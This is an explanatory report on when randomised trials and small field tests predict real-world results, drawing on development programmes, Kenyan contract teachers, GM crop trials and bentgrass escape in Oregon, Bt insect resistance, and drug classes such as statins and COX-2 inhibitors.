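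The Rwandan government asked J-PAL about a Kenyan programme that used a ten-minute video and some statistics to warn teenagers that older men were more likely to have HIV. In a randomised trial, the programme cut pregnancies by older men by more than 60% within a year, probably because the girls had not known about the higher risk. J-PAL and a Rwandan health agency spent two weeks surveying teenagers and found that most girls in Rwanda already knew about it. The teenagers also greatly overestimated how common HIV was. Some 42% thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had it, while the true rate among Rwandan men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7%, compared with 28% in the Kenyan district. Accurate figures might therefore have made girls less careful, and J-PAL advised Rwanda to try something else.

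The survey was far quicker than a second trial, and it probably prevented a mistake. It could do so only because J-PAL had a plausible explanation of why the programme worked. J-PAL's staff admit that they had little evidence for that explanation and could not rule out that the programme would have worked in Rwanda too. Regulators who use this method are relying on the explanation as well as the trial. The explanation deserves the most scrutiny when it is a reason to approve something, because a wrong one could expose a whole country to a harmful or useless programme.

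### Opower's first ten sites

Few programmes have gone through randomised trials in more than a handful of places, so researchers can rarely check how well early trials predict later ones. One exception is a programme run by Opower, a company that works with American electricity utilities. Opower posts households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. By February 2013 the letters had been through 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101.

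The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% on average at the first ten sites, but by only 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott used the results from the first ten to predict the savings at the later sites, trying two standard ways of adjusting for differences between households, such as electric heating and house size. The predictions were still too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by 560 to 920 million dollars.

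The method with the larger error gave a worse prediction than making no adjustment. It predicted that the later sites would save more than the first ten, because homes with electric heating saved more and made up about 36% of homes at the later sites, compared with 12% at the first ten. The later sites saved less because they also differed in ways the household data did not capture.

Allcott traces part of the gap to which utilities joined first. Those in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait for evidence that the programme worked, and their customers responded less. Many utilities also began with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to save. Each further group of customers a utility added saved about 0.09 percentage points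 less than the one before. Starting with the most responsive customers was sensible, as Allcott says, but it made the early results a poor guide to the later ones. Differences in the utilities' size, ownership and customers explained only just under a third of the decline over time.

The programme still worked, with all 111 estimates showing savings, from 0.5% to 2.6%. After ten trials, someone would have correctly concluded that the letters save electricity, but might have been wrong about whether they save enough to be worth the postage. This was an easy case for generalising, since the letters were nearly the same everywhere and very few households opted out. The effects of a programme that depends on the skill of local staff would probably vary more.

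Allcott found that randomised trials elsewhere still predicted a site's result more accurately than an estimate made at the site itself without a control group. He also calculates that choosing the trial sites at random would have improved the predictions, even with fairly few sites.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

Allcott's sites differed mostly in their customers and utilities. In Kenya, researchers used a contract-teacher programme to test whether it matters who runs a programme. Contract teachers earn much less than civil servants, and schools can decline to renew their short contracts if they teach badly. Earlier trials run by charities had produced good results. In one of them, in western Kenya, pupils with contract teachers scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than pupils with civil-service teachers.

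When the Kenyan government planned a national contract-teacher scheme, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the idea in 192 schools from all eight provinces (*Scaling Up What Works*, 2013). They randomly assigned 64 schools to get a contract teacher each through the charity World Vision, 64 to get one each through the Ministry of Education, and 64 to get none. In the charity's schools, test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 57% of their peers. In the ministry's schools, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

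The schools were spread across the country, and Bold and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on location. Because the researchers assigned schools to the charity or the ministry at random, the difference between the two almost certainly came from how each ran the scheme. A reviewer who had worried only about whether results from western Kenya would apply in Nairobi would have missed this problem.

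It is less clear what the ministry did wrong. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, the ministry's contract teachers were present 63% of the time, compared with 73% for the charity's. The ministry paid its teachers three months late on average, while the charity paid two months late, and 85% of the ministry's schools received an inspection visit, compared with 96% of the charity's. Of the problems with pay and supervision that Bold and colleagues examined, only late pay was associated with significantly smaller gains in test scores.

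They also point to the teachers' union. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers without waiting for the results. The union demanded permanent jobs for them. Contract teachers in the ministry's schools were more likely to say that the union represented them, and the pupils of those who said so improved less on tests. These teachers may have expected to keep their jobs however well they taught. This would be an effect of scale. A union has little reason to fight over a few dozen teachers, so the earlier charity-run trials were too small to reveal it.

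J-PAL reports that one version of the ministry's scheme, which combined higher pay, training for school committees and central hiring, raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations. This is encouraging, but only four schools had that combination, and it was the best of the eight tested. A government would be unwise to hire thousands of teachers based on this result without another trial.

### Patients in drug trials

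Patients in drug trials are not a random sample of the people who will later take the drug, because they must be in a position to join, meet the entry criteria and agree to take part. Deaton and Cartwright note that women and members of minorities have pushed to be included in drug trials because they doubt that results from mostly healthy young white men apply to them.

Hospitals that host drug trials are also unusual. Allcott compared the 1,722 American hospitals that had hosted one with those that had not. The trial hospitals are larger, more often urban, and in counties with higher incomes and more education. They have more advanced equipment, and fewer of their patients die of heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. They do worse on some measures, including complications, though this may be because they treat sicker people. The comparison does not cover how old or ill the trial patients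 were, so a regulator has to check this by comparing the patients in each trial with everyone who has the disease.

Hospital quality probably affects the results of an operation more than those of a pill. Allcott's example is carotid endarterectomy, in which a surgeon clears a blocked artery in the neck. Two large trials in the 1990s found that it worked fairly well, and surgeons began performing it almost twice as often. But the trials had accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Wennberg and colleagues later found that patients died significantly more often at hospitals outside the trials, and that drugs might have been better for some patients.

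A drug that works the same way in everyone may still not be worth taking for everyone. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis has argued that medical trials agree across settings if researchers compare relative effects, such as "a quarter fewer heart attacks". Deaton and Cartwright find this hard to believe. Suppose Ioannidis is right about a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks and causes serious bleeding in 1% of the people who take it. If 8% of the trial's patients would otherwise have had a heart attack, the drug prevents two heart attacks for every case of bleeding. If doctors prescribe it to healthier people, of whom only 2% would otherwise have had one, it causes two cases of bleeding for every heart attack it prevents. The relative effect is the same in both groups, but most of the second group would be better off without the drug.

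### What to check before relying on a trial

*External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (Williams, 2018) lists ways a new setting can differ from the trial's, including the location, the people, the organisation in charge, the scale and the period. A reader can find most of these details in the trial's methods section.

Ideally, researchers draw a trial's sites at random from all the places that might use the technology, but more often the sites volunteer. In the 1980s, evaluators of the US government's job training programme approached 200 training centres, and 16 agreed to take part. It helps to know how many sites refused and why, because those that expected poor results had good reason to refuse. If a robotaxi company chose the first neighbourhoods itself, its safety record there may be weak evidence of how safe its cars would be on the streets it avoided.

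If the inventor's staff ran the pilot and ordinary clinics, schools or drivers will take over after release, the regulator should expect a smaller benefit than the pilot showed. Deaton and Cartwright cite Vivalt's finding that trials run by governments typically show smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. The remedy is to have the eventual operator run part of the trial, as the Kenyan ministry did.

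A reader should compare the people the trial admitted with the people the proposed approval would cover. If the trial excluded people with kidney disease and a third of the likely patients have it, the regulator can require another trial or leave those with the disease out of the approval. A reader should also compare the uses tested with the uses expected, because the prompts in an AI developer's tests may differ from what people later ask the model to do.

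A trial's result depends on what the new technology was compared with. In five of six countries, a programme that gave very poor families livestock, training and support left them lastingly better off. A similar programme in southern India had no measurable effect, and Deaton and Cartwright explain that the control group there could get much the same help from other sources. The results of the Farm Scale Evaluations, British trials of herbicide-tolerant crops, likewise depended on which weedkillers farmers used on the conventional crops. The comparison can also go out of date. If doctors switch to a better standard antibiotic after a trial ends, the drug it tested may have no advantage by the time it reaches patients.

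## What a contained field trial leaves out

A trial can include the right people and places and still miss harm that appears only with many users or after many years. For example, developers test GM crops on small, contained plots, but farmers may then sow them on millions of hectares.

### Europe's step-by-step rule

The preamble to the European Union's 2001 directive sets out a step-by-step rule. Developers may move to a larger, less contained release only if an evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one will protect health and the environment. A crop must also have had satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect before it goes on sale.

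The step-by-step rule isn't a separate legal requirement, because it is in the preamble and not in the binding articles. *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (von Kries and Winter, 2011) explains that it still guides how authorities read those articles. Austria has made it a condition of approval in national law. Outside Europe, the United States has a similar sentence in a guidance paper, Brazil has no such rule, and China requires three stages of field testing but judges the results by vague standards.

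In Europe, the applicant has to show that a release will do no harm. If the authority has good reason to suspect a particular harm, it can demand more tests. It must refuse approval if the applicant could have tested for that harm at an earlier step. It may not approve the crop and rely on later monitoring to settle the question.

Applicants sometimes ask to skip a test because nobody noticed adverse effects at earlier steps. Von Kries and Winter accept this only if an earlier step tested for the effect in question. Suppose a company has grown GM oilseed rape on 20 plots for three years and reports no harm. If its staff counted bees but never searched neighbouring fields for stray seedlings, the report is no evidence about whether the crop spreads.

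However, Von Kries and Winter point out that the rule has a gap, because no authority can order a test during one step solely to inform the next. An authority can refuse the next application for lack of evidence, but the company may have finished its trials by then. They suggest that authorities publish non-binding guidance on which tests belong at which step, so that a company knows what to measure before its trials end.

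### The Farm Scale Evaluations

Britain once ran a large trial to answer a question that small plots had left open. By the late 1990s, several GM herbicide-tolerant crops were close to approval. According to a UK Parliament briefing, they had already been through small field trials, which began in 1989 for oilseed rape. Squire, one of the scientists who later ran the larger trial, recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that plot-scale comparisons had found little or no ecological effect from the added gene itself.

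Conservationists were more worried about the herbicide. A farmer can spray a herbicide-tolerant crop while it is growing with a broad-spectrum herbicide, which kills most other plants, including large weeds that ordinary herbicides miss. British farmers grow beet, maize and oilseed rape as a break between years of cereals, and Squire describes these breaks as probably the last general chance for broadleaved weeds to reproduce. Insects feed on the weeds, and farmland birds feed on the insects and seeds. English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, raised the issue, and in 1998 the government agreed to trials on working farms.

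The researchers split each field in two and chose at random which half would get the GM crop. The farmer sowed a conventional variety in the other half and controlled its weeds in the usual way. Both halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, so differences between farms largely cancelled out. The statisticians reviewed earlier data and calculated that they would need 60 to 75 fields per crop to detect an effect above the natural variation. They eventually used 68 fields of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter oilseed rape, according to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*. Most earlier field studies of GM crops had far less statistical power.

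The trial compared two ways of farming. *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (2003) describes the project as a study of crop management rather than of genetic modification. If the researchers had sprayed both halves with the same herbicide, they would have isolated the effect of the gene, but no farmer would grow the crops that way. Chris Pollock, who chaired the steering committee, told Walgate in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* that breeders can also produce herbicide-tolerant crops without genetic modification. Such a crop would presumably affect weeds in much the same way.

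The first column of results below comes from *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Heard and colleagues, 2003). The other two come from *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks* (Firbank, Rothery and colleagues, 2006), which reports a later count of the weed seeds left in the soil. Each figure compares the GM half with the conventional half, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

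| Crop | Weight of weeds late in the season | Weed seeds in soil after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | One-third to one-sixth as much | 21% fewer (8% to 33% fewer) | 5% fewer (19% fewer to 11% more) |
| Spring oilseed rape | One-third to one-sixth as much | 22% fewer (6% to 34% fewer) | 20% fewer (5% to 33% fewer) |
| Maize | 82% more | 23% more (0% to 50% more) | 33% more (6% to 68% more) |

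GM beet and rape were worse for weeds than the conventional crops, and GM maize was better. Early in the season, though, the GM halves of the beet and rape fields had more weeds, because farmers had not yet sprayed them. At one point the conventional beet had about a fifth as many weeds as the GM beet. Researchers who stopped counting then would have concluded that GM beet was good for wildlife.

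The maize result also changed with time. Heard and colleagues could not detect a difference in weed seeds in the soil after maize, but Firbank and colleagues found one with samples from more fields. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since the halves assigned to GM maize had 11% more weed seeds before sowing, while the GM halves of the beet fields had 11% fewer. Neither starting difference was significant, but each was in the same direction as that crop's later result. The rape result is more convincing because the two halves started out almost equal.

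Even this trial covered only one season of GM crops in each field, before the farmer went back to conventional ones. It could show how weeds respond to one year of a new herbicide but not whether they would evolve resistance if farmers sprayed it year after year. Firbank and colleagues expected the differences after maize and spring rape to grow with each rotation if farmers kept managing the crops the same way. Supporters of the technology replied that farmers could compensate by leaving more weeds elsewhere. Squire notes that the experiment could not test that claim, and doubts that many farmers would leave the extra weeds voluntarily.

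### The maize decision

About three-quarters of the farmers in the maize trials sprayed their conventional half with atrazine, a herbicide so effective that few weeds survived. GM maize had done better than conventional maize grown mostly with a herbicide that the European Union was withdrawing by the time the results came out.

In March 2004, a committee of MPs called the maize comparison invalid and said that nobody should grow the crop commercially until researchers had retested it, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). The trial's scientists had meanwhile compared the GM maize fields with conventional fields where farmers had not used atrazine. The Independent reported that they found about 1.5 times as much wildlife in the GM fields, a smaller advantage than before.

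The government's scientific advisers were more cautious. In ACRE's *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004), they wrote that conventional maize grown without atrazine or its chemical relatives had about as many weeds as GM maize, and that the herbicides replacing atrazine might give the same result, but they accepted that they needed more information. The analysis included only four fields free of atrazine and its relatives, too few to settle the question either way. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, nevertheless called the MPs' criticisms misleading, as Times Higher Education's *Royal Society clashes with UK Parliamentary Committee over farm scale GM trials* (2004) reported. The MPs had a good point about maize, but it did not affect the results for beet and rape.

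The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the decision on 9 March 2004. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the government would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU if farmers managed them as in the trials. It agreed in principle to GM maize on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as they had in the trials, or in another way that did no environmental harm. The licence holder would also have to monitor changes in herbicide use on conventional maize, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew the licence after October 2006.

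The first condition was a sensible use of a single trial because it kept the approval close to what the researchers had tested. The second was weaker. Andrew George, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked why the government would license the crop before October 2006 if it needed new evidence by then. John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, argued that the trials should have been longer, since farmers in North America had needed more herbicide as weeds became resistant.

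ACRE saw no need for longer trials. It thought case-by-case risk assessment and monitoring after release were the best way to find long-term effects, and said releases of GM crops "are not irreversible" because the government can withdraw the seed from sale. This was never tested on maize, because Bayer gave up its plans to grow the crop in Britain on 31 March. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reported that the company blamed government constraints for making the crop uneconomic.

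ACRE's argument was reasonable for maize, which has no wild relatives in Britain and rarely survives the winter there, but less so for oilseed rape, whose seeds can lie in the soil for years. In 2003, some farmers who had hosted the trials wanted to sow ordinary rape in the same fields. Squire and the other researchers ran thousands of simulations but could not guarantee that leftover GM plants would make up less than 1% of a crop sown two years after the GM one. The government asked the farmers not to sow rape that year.

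### Bentgrass in Oregon

A crop that lives for many years and spreads by wind is even harder to withdraw. Monsanto and the lawn-care company Scotts engineered creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass, to survive the herbicide glyphosate. High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* (2018) reports that dozens of early field trials went well. The US Department of Agriculture then let Scotts plant much larger fields to produce seed, although it had not yet approved the grass for general release.

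The Oregon fields covered 162 hectares, according to *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization* (Zapiola and Mallory-Smith, 2017). They lay inside a 4,500-hectare control area, where growers had to keep the grass a set distance from related plants. Mallory-Smith told High Country News she had warned the department that allowing fields this large amounted to releasing the grass.

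Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, used 138 ordinary bentgrass plants to detect pollen spreading from fields of the modified grass. They grew seedlings from the plants' seed and sprayed them with glyphosate, which the modified grass resists. Seventy-five of the plants had produced resistant seedlings, and the farthest of these plants was 21 km from the fields. The researchers also found the resistance gene in wild plants up to 14 km away. Most of the spread was within 2 km downwind.

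A trial on a small plot would probably have missed the pollen that travelled farthest. If the amount of pollen reaching a distant place is proportional to the area planted, and 162 hectares produce on average one detectable cross at 21 km, then one hectare would have about a 0.6% chance of producing any at that distance. The researchers could monitor the right place with the right test and still find nothing, because they had planted too little grass.

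The grass spread by seed as well as pollen. In August 2003, strong winds blew cut seed heads off the Oregon fields. Scotts destroyed the crop after that harvest and began removing escaped plants. Between 2003 and 2006, Zapiola and Mallory-Smith collected seed from ordinary creeping bentgrass and tested the seedlings for the gene. The share with the gene fell from 2.7% to zero, but that decline did not mean the escape was ending. In 2006, 62% of the creeping bentgrass plants they tested along canals, roads and ditches carried the gene, and most had probably grown from escaped seed. The team did not survey the same places every year, so the figures are not an exact trend, but it still found resistant plants every year from 2008 to 2016.

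Spraying glyphosate helped the resistant bentgrass persist. Resistant bentgrass has no advantage over ordinary bentgrass without the herbicide, but farmers and irrigation staff regularly used it along the waterways. A greenhouse trial without glyphosate would have correctly shown that the two kinds of grass competed equally well, but it would have poorly predicted what happened in the ditches.

High Country News reports that the grass is not a catastrophe, but it clogs irrigation ditches. Controlling it costs a reported $250,000 a year in one county, which it reached from separate seed fields in Idaho. The Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007. Ten years later, after the company had promised never to sell the grass, the department stopped regulating it. ScottsMiracle-Gro says in *Glyphosate Tolerant Creeping Bentgrass Resources* that finds are consistently decreasing and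 that other herbicides work. Local people told High Country News that nobody expects to get rid of the grass entirely. Mallory-Smith is more worried about a future escape by a plant that tolerates drought or salt, because such a plant would have an advantage even where nobody sprayed.

### How many seasons are enough

Bentgrass spread within a year, but other plants may need a rare good season to spread. Suppose a plant's numbers fall by 40% in three years out of four and increase sixfold in the fourth. Over the four years they grow by about 30% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 6 ≈ 1.3), so the plant is slowly invading. If good years come at random, a three-year trial has a 42% chance of including none (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and in that case researchers would only see the plant decline.

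*Can We Use Experiments and Models in Predicting the Invasiveness of Genetically Engineered Organisms?* (Kareiva, Parker and Pascual, 1996) uses data from an unusually thorough British experiment to examine what researchers would have concluded from only some of its sites and years. Crawley and colleagues had sown GM and ordinary canola (oilseed rape) in natural habitats at 12 sites over three years. Shorter and smaller trials often gave poor predictions of the canola's ability to invade, because its survival and growth varied so much from place to place and year to year.

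The conclusion of an unreliable trial can still be correct, as the reassuring one was here. Crawley and colleagues followed GM and ordinary versions of four crops for ten years and reported in *Transgenic Crops in Natural Habitats* (2001) that the GM plants never became invasive or outlasted the ordinary ones. All the canola, maize and beet had died out within four years. These plants had traits such as herbicide tolerance, which are of little use in the wild, so the result is weak evidence about crops engineered to withstand drought.

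### When users affect one another

A trial with few users, however long, cannot reveal effects that appear only when many people use the technology. In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that each person or field would fare the same no matter how many others had the technology. This is nearly true for a painkiller but false for a pesticide or a crop that kills insects, because each user changes the weeds or pests that everyone else has to deal with. AI agents that will interact mainly with one another raise a similar problem.

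Scale effects can also be good. *Bt crops* carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce a protein that kills certain insects. After Bt maize became common in the American Midwest, the European corn borer declined across the region. *Areawide Suppression of European Corn Borer with Bt Maize Reaps Savings to Non-Bt Maize Growers* (Hutchison et al., 2010) estimated that farmers in five states gained almost $7 billion over 14 years. Well over half went to growers of ordinary maize, who had fewer pests without paying for Bt seed. A trial comparing Bt plots with neighbouring ordinary plots would have missed this benefit, since the decline in pests helped both.

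Containment makes such effects harder to study because a barrier that keeps pollen in also prevents researchers from seeing where it would have gone. If nothing escapes, the trial is evidence that the barrier works, but not that the plant would be harmless without it. Researchers can safely study parts of the process, such as how long pollen lives, and combine the results in a model, but the model is reliable only if it includes the important routes of escape. In Oregon, a model of pollen alone would have left out the seed heads that blew away.

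A regulator therefore has to accept some risk to learn about spread. Von Kries and Winter's condition helps limit that risk, because each small reduction in containment should come with a test for a named way the technology could spread. If nobody tests for that kind of spread, the larger release creates the risk without providing the information.

### Bt crops and resistance

With Bt crops, scientists foresaw the main scale effect before release. Insects that survive the toxin pass on their genes, so widespread planting favours resistant insects. A small trial would hardly ever reveal this. Suppose one in a thousand copies of an insect gene confers resistance, and an insect needs two such copies to survive on the crop. Only one insect in a million has two. A plot with 50,000 caterpillars would have about a 5% chance of containing a resistant one, while a million such plots would contain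 about 50,000.

One remedy, based on population models, is for farmers to plant ordinary crops on part of their land, called a *refuge*, where insects without resistance survive in large numbers. The few resistant insects from the Bt fields will almost always mate with insects from the refuge, and their offspring inherit only one resistant copy. If the Bt crop contains enough toxin to kill those offspring, resistance spreads very slowly.

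A simple version of the model shows how much depends on the dose. Let q be the share of gene copies that are resistant, f the share of insects that grow up in the refuge, and h the share of insects with one resistant copy that survive on the Bt crop. All insects survive in the refuge, while on the Bt crop all those with two resistant copies survive and all those with none die. An insect with one copy therefore has an overall chance of survival of s = f + (1 − f)h. If the survivors mate at random, the share of resistant copies in the next generation is

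q′ = [q² + q(1 − q)s] / [q² + 2q(1 − q)s + (1 − q)²f]

Starting from one resistant copy in a thousand, the number of generations before half the copies are resistant is roughly as follows.

| Share of insects in refuges | Crop kills all insects with one resistant copy | 10% of them survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 generations | 17 generations |
| 5% | 60 generations | 6 generations |

With a 20% refuge and a high enough dose of toxin, resistance would take centuries to develop in an insect that breeds once a year. If a tenth of the insects with one copy of the resistance gene survive, it would take less than two decades. Regulators therefore need to know what fraction survive, which scientists can measure in a laboratory before release once they have found resistant insects to breed from. Regulators also need to know how many farmers will plant refuges, which can't be measured in a laboratory.

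American regulators required refuges for Bt cotton from its first commercial season in 1996, and the results have been mixed. Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière (2023), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, reviewed 73 cases, each covering one pest species, one toxin and one country. They classified a case as *practical resistance* when more than half the insects in a population were resistant and the crop worked less well in the field. The number of such cases rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. In another 17 cases, insects had become less susceptible but the crop still worked. In the remaining 30, susceptibility had not declined.

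The number rose from 3 to 26 partly because farmers were growing more kinds of Bt crop in more countries, and had been doing so for longer. But resistance also tended to develop where the models predicted it would. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, became resistant in India, where few farmers planted refuges, but remained susceptible in Arizona, where farmers planted plenty of them. The United States later eradicated the insect by combining Bt cotton with other measures, including the release of sterile moths.

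Regulators only partly acted on a warning about the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. The first Bt maize against rootworm did not contain a high dose of toxin, and many larvae survived on it. Most members of an expert panel favoured a 50% refuge, but the US Environmental Protection Agency required only 20% when it approved the crop in 2003. By 2009, some Iowa farmers who had grown the same kind of Bt maize for at least three years in a row had badly damaged fields. Gassmann and colleagues (2011) confirmed in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* that the insects there were resistant.

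*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Ye et al., 2025) combined 12 years of university field trials with surveys of what farmers planted in ten Corn Belt states. As farmers planted more rootworm-resistant maize, it protected roots less well, even though the number of rootworms was falling. Many farmers, especially in the eastern states, were paying for protection against a pest too scarce to justify the cost, and were helping that pest become resistant. A farmer could have learned from a single year's field trial whether the seed was worth buying that season, but not how much protection would be left after most of the neighbours had bought it too.

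## When one product can speak for its class

Farmers grew an older kind of Bt maize against corn borers and a newer kind against rootworms. Rootworms in Iowa became resistant to the newer kind while corn borers were still susceptible to the older one. Anyone who judged the newer kind by the older one's record would have expected it to last much longer than it did.

Regulators often have to judge a whole class of products from a trial of one, because companies bring out new drugs, seeds and AI models faster than anyone can run long trials of them. How far regulators can rely on that one trial depends mainly on how much the products in the class differ.

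### How much products differ

Suppose each product in a class has its own true effect, and these effects vary around the class average with variance T (the square of their standard deviation). A trial of one product estimates its effect with a squared standard error S. A regulator then uses the estimate to predict the effect of a second product that nobody has tested. The prediction can go wrong because the trial missed the first product's true effect, because the first product is better or worse than the class average, or because the second one is. If these errors are independent, their variances add up:

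variance of the prediction error = S + T + T = S + 2T

Suppose a trial finds that one drug raises a health score by 10 points with a standard error of 2, so S, the squared standard error, is 4. If every drug in the class has the same effect, T, the variance of effects across the class, is 0, and the 95% range for an untested drug is about 6 to 14, the same as for the tested one. If the drugs' effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, T is 25 and the variance of the prediction for an untested drug is S + 2T = 54. Its range is then about −4 to 24, and it has roughly a 9% chance of doing harm.

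A larger trial of the same drug would barely narrow the range for an untested one. With a hundred times as many patients, S would fall from 4 to 0.04, but the range would still be about −4 to 24. The larger trial also couldn't show whether T is 0 or 25, because measuring how much products differ requires testing more than one.

Testing more products helps. If researchers test k products in equal-sized trials and average the results, the variance for the next product is T + (S + T)/k. The table assumes that the average is still 10 and that the results vary as much as expected when T is 25.

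| Products tested | Range for an untested product if the regulator already knows T | Rough range if the regulator has to estimate T from the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 to 24 | Cannot be calculated |
| 2 | −2 to 22 | −70 to 90 |
| 5 | −1 to 21 | −5 to 25 |
| 20 | 0 to 20 | −1 to 21 |

Two products give a poor estimate of T, because they may be close together or far apart by luck. Five give a much better one. With more than five, the range narrows slowly and never becomes much narrower than 0 to 20, because the next product will still differ from the average however well researchers know that average.

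Whether one product can represent its class also depends on which effect the regulator has in mind. Drugs in a class may all lower blood pressure by the same amount but differ greatly in how often they damage the liver.

### What can stand in for more trials

Regulators rarely have twenty trials of twenty products, so they look for other reasons to think T is small, such as a shared mechanism. Two drugs that block the same enzyme will probably have similar effects on whatever that enzyme controls, but they may differ in how long they stay in the body and what else they act on.

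A shared manufacturing process is a reason to expect similar purity and strength across products. The products can also share a fault, such as a contaminated ingredient.

Generic drugs are the clearest case in which trials of one product can support the approval of another. The maker of a generic usually gives both versions to a few dozen volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood, rather than repeating the original trials. American regulators generally require an equivalence test with fixed limits, in which the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average absorption must lie between 80% and 125%. The test can be this small because both products contain the same active molecule, so the main thing left to check is how much of it the body absorbs.

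The most direct evidence is a record of similar products behaving alike, because it measures T instead of giving a reason for it. But the record covers only products like the ones already tested, and companies often develop a new product because it is different.

### Statins

ACE inhibitors are a class of blood-pressure drugs whose members behaved alike. Garg and Yusuf (1995) pooled 32 trials of these drugs in 7,105 patients with heart failure. About 16% of patients on an ACE inhibitor died, compared with 22% in the control groups, and the benefit was similar for several drugs in the class.

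Statins, which lower cholesterol by blocking a liver enzyme, have prevented heart disease almost as consistently. These four large trials each tested a different statin and used slightly different definitions of a serious coronary event.

| Trial | Statin | Patients | Fall in serious coronary events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4S | Simvastatin | 4,444 | 34% |
| WOSCOPS | Pravastatin | 6,595 | 31% |
| AFCAPS/TexCAPS | Lovastatin | 6,605 | 37% |
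| ASCOT-LLA | Atorvastatin | 10,305 | 36% |

The four results have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Judging by the trials' margins of error, chance alone would have produced about 7, so the best estimate of T for this benefit is zero. A regulator with these results could reasonably expect a new statin to prevent heart attacks if it lowered cholesterol as much as the others.

Cerivastatin, which Bayer began selling in the United States in the late 1990s, lowered cholesterol. All statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys, but cerivastatin caused it far more often, and Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001. Staffa, Chang and Green (2002), in *Cerivastatin and Reports of Fatal Rhabdomyolysis*, counted 3.16 reported deaths per million American prescriptions for cerivastatin, compared with at most 0.19 for any other statin.

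Doctors don't report every case, so Graham and colleagues (2004) used health insurers' records. They estimated that 5.3 in 10,000 people who took cerivastatin alone went to hospital with rhabdomyolysis each year, compared with 0.4 in 10,000 for three other statins. Among people who also took a fibrate, another type of cholesterol drug, the rate was about one in ten with cerivastatin and 6 in 10,000 with the other three statins. The cerivastatin figures come from few cases, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

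An ordinary trial could easily have missed cerivastatin's high rate of rhabdomyolysis. If 1,500 people took the drug alone for a year at the rate Graham and colleagues found, there was a 45% chance that none would develop the condition. The good record of the older statins was weak evidence too. Five were already on the American market, and even if none of them had an unusually high rate, up to 45% of future statins still could, by the exact version of the rule of three. A bell curve fitted to those five would have made such an outlier look almost impossible, so for rare, severe harms it is safer to count the products with high rates than to average the rates across products.

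A small study of how cerivastatin differed from other statins would have been more useful than either. Backman and colleagues (2002) gave ten healthy volunteers cerivastatin with and without gemfibrozil, the fibrate involved in many of the deaths, and found that gemfibrozil raised the amount of cerivastatin in the blood more than fivefold. They ran the study after cerivastatin was withdrawn, but an experiment this small could have been done before approval. The statins' shared mechanism was a good reason to expect the same benefit from all of them, but not to expect the body to clear them all in the same way.

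### COX-2 inhibitors

Common painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers, so companies developed drugs that act mainly on COX-2. The best known were Merck's rofecoxib (Vioxx) and Pfizer's celecoxib (Celebrex).

| Trial | Comparison | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, 2000 | Rofecoxib or naproxen | 8,076 | Heart attacks in 0.4% and 0.1% |
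| APPROVe, 2005 | Rofecoxib or placebo | 2,586 | Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in 3.6% and 2.0% |
| APC, 2005 | Celecoxib at 800 mg a day, 400 mg a day, or placebo | 2,035 | Heart attack, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death in 3.4%, 2.3% and 1.0% |
| PRECISION, 2016 | Celecoxib at about 200 mg a day, naproxen or ibuprofen | 24,081 | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in 2.3%, 2.5% and 2.7% |

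Merck argued that the difference in VIGOR arose because naproxen protects the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. APPROVe had one, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004 when the results came in.

Regulators then had to decide what rofecoxib's failure implied for celecoxib. An earlier trial of about 8,000 patients had found no extra heart attacks with celecoxib, but it compared the drug with ibuprofen and diclofenac, which might carry risks of their own. A few months after rofecoxib's failure, APC found that high doses of celecoxib were dangerous too. The FDA left the drug on sale with a prominent warning, and Pfizer funded PRECISION to test it at ordinary doses.

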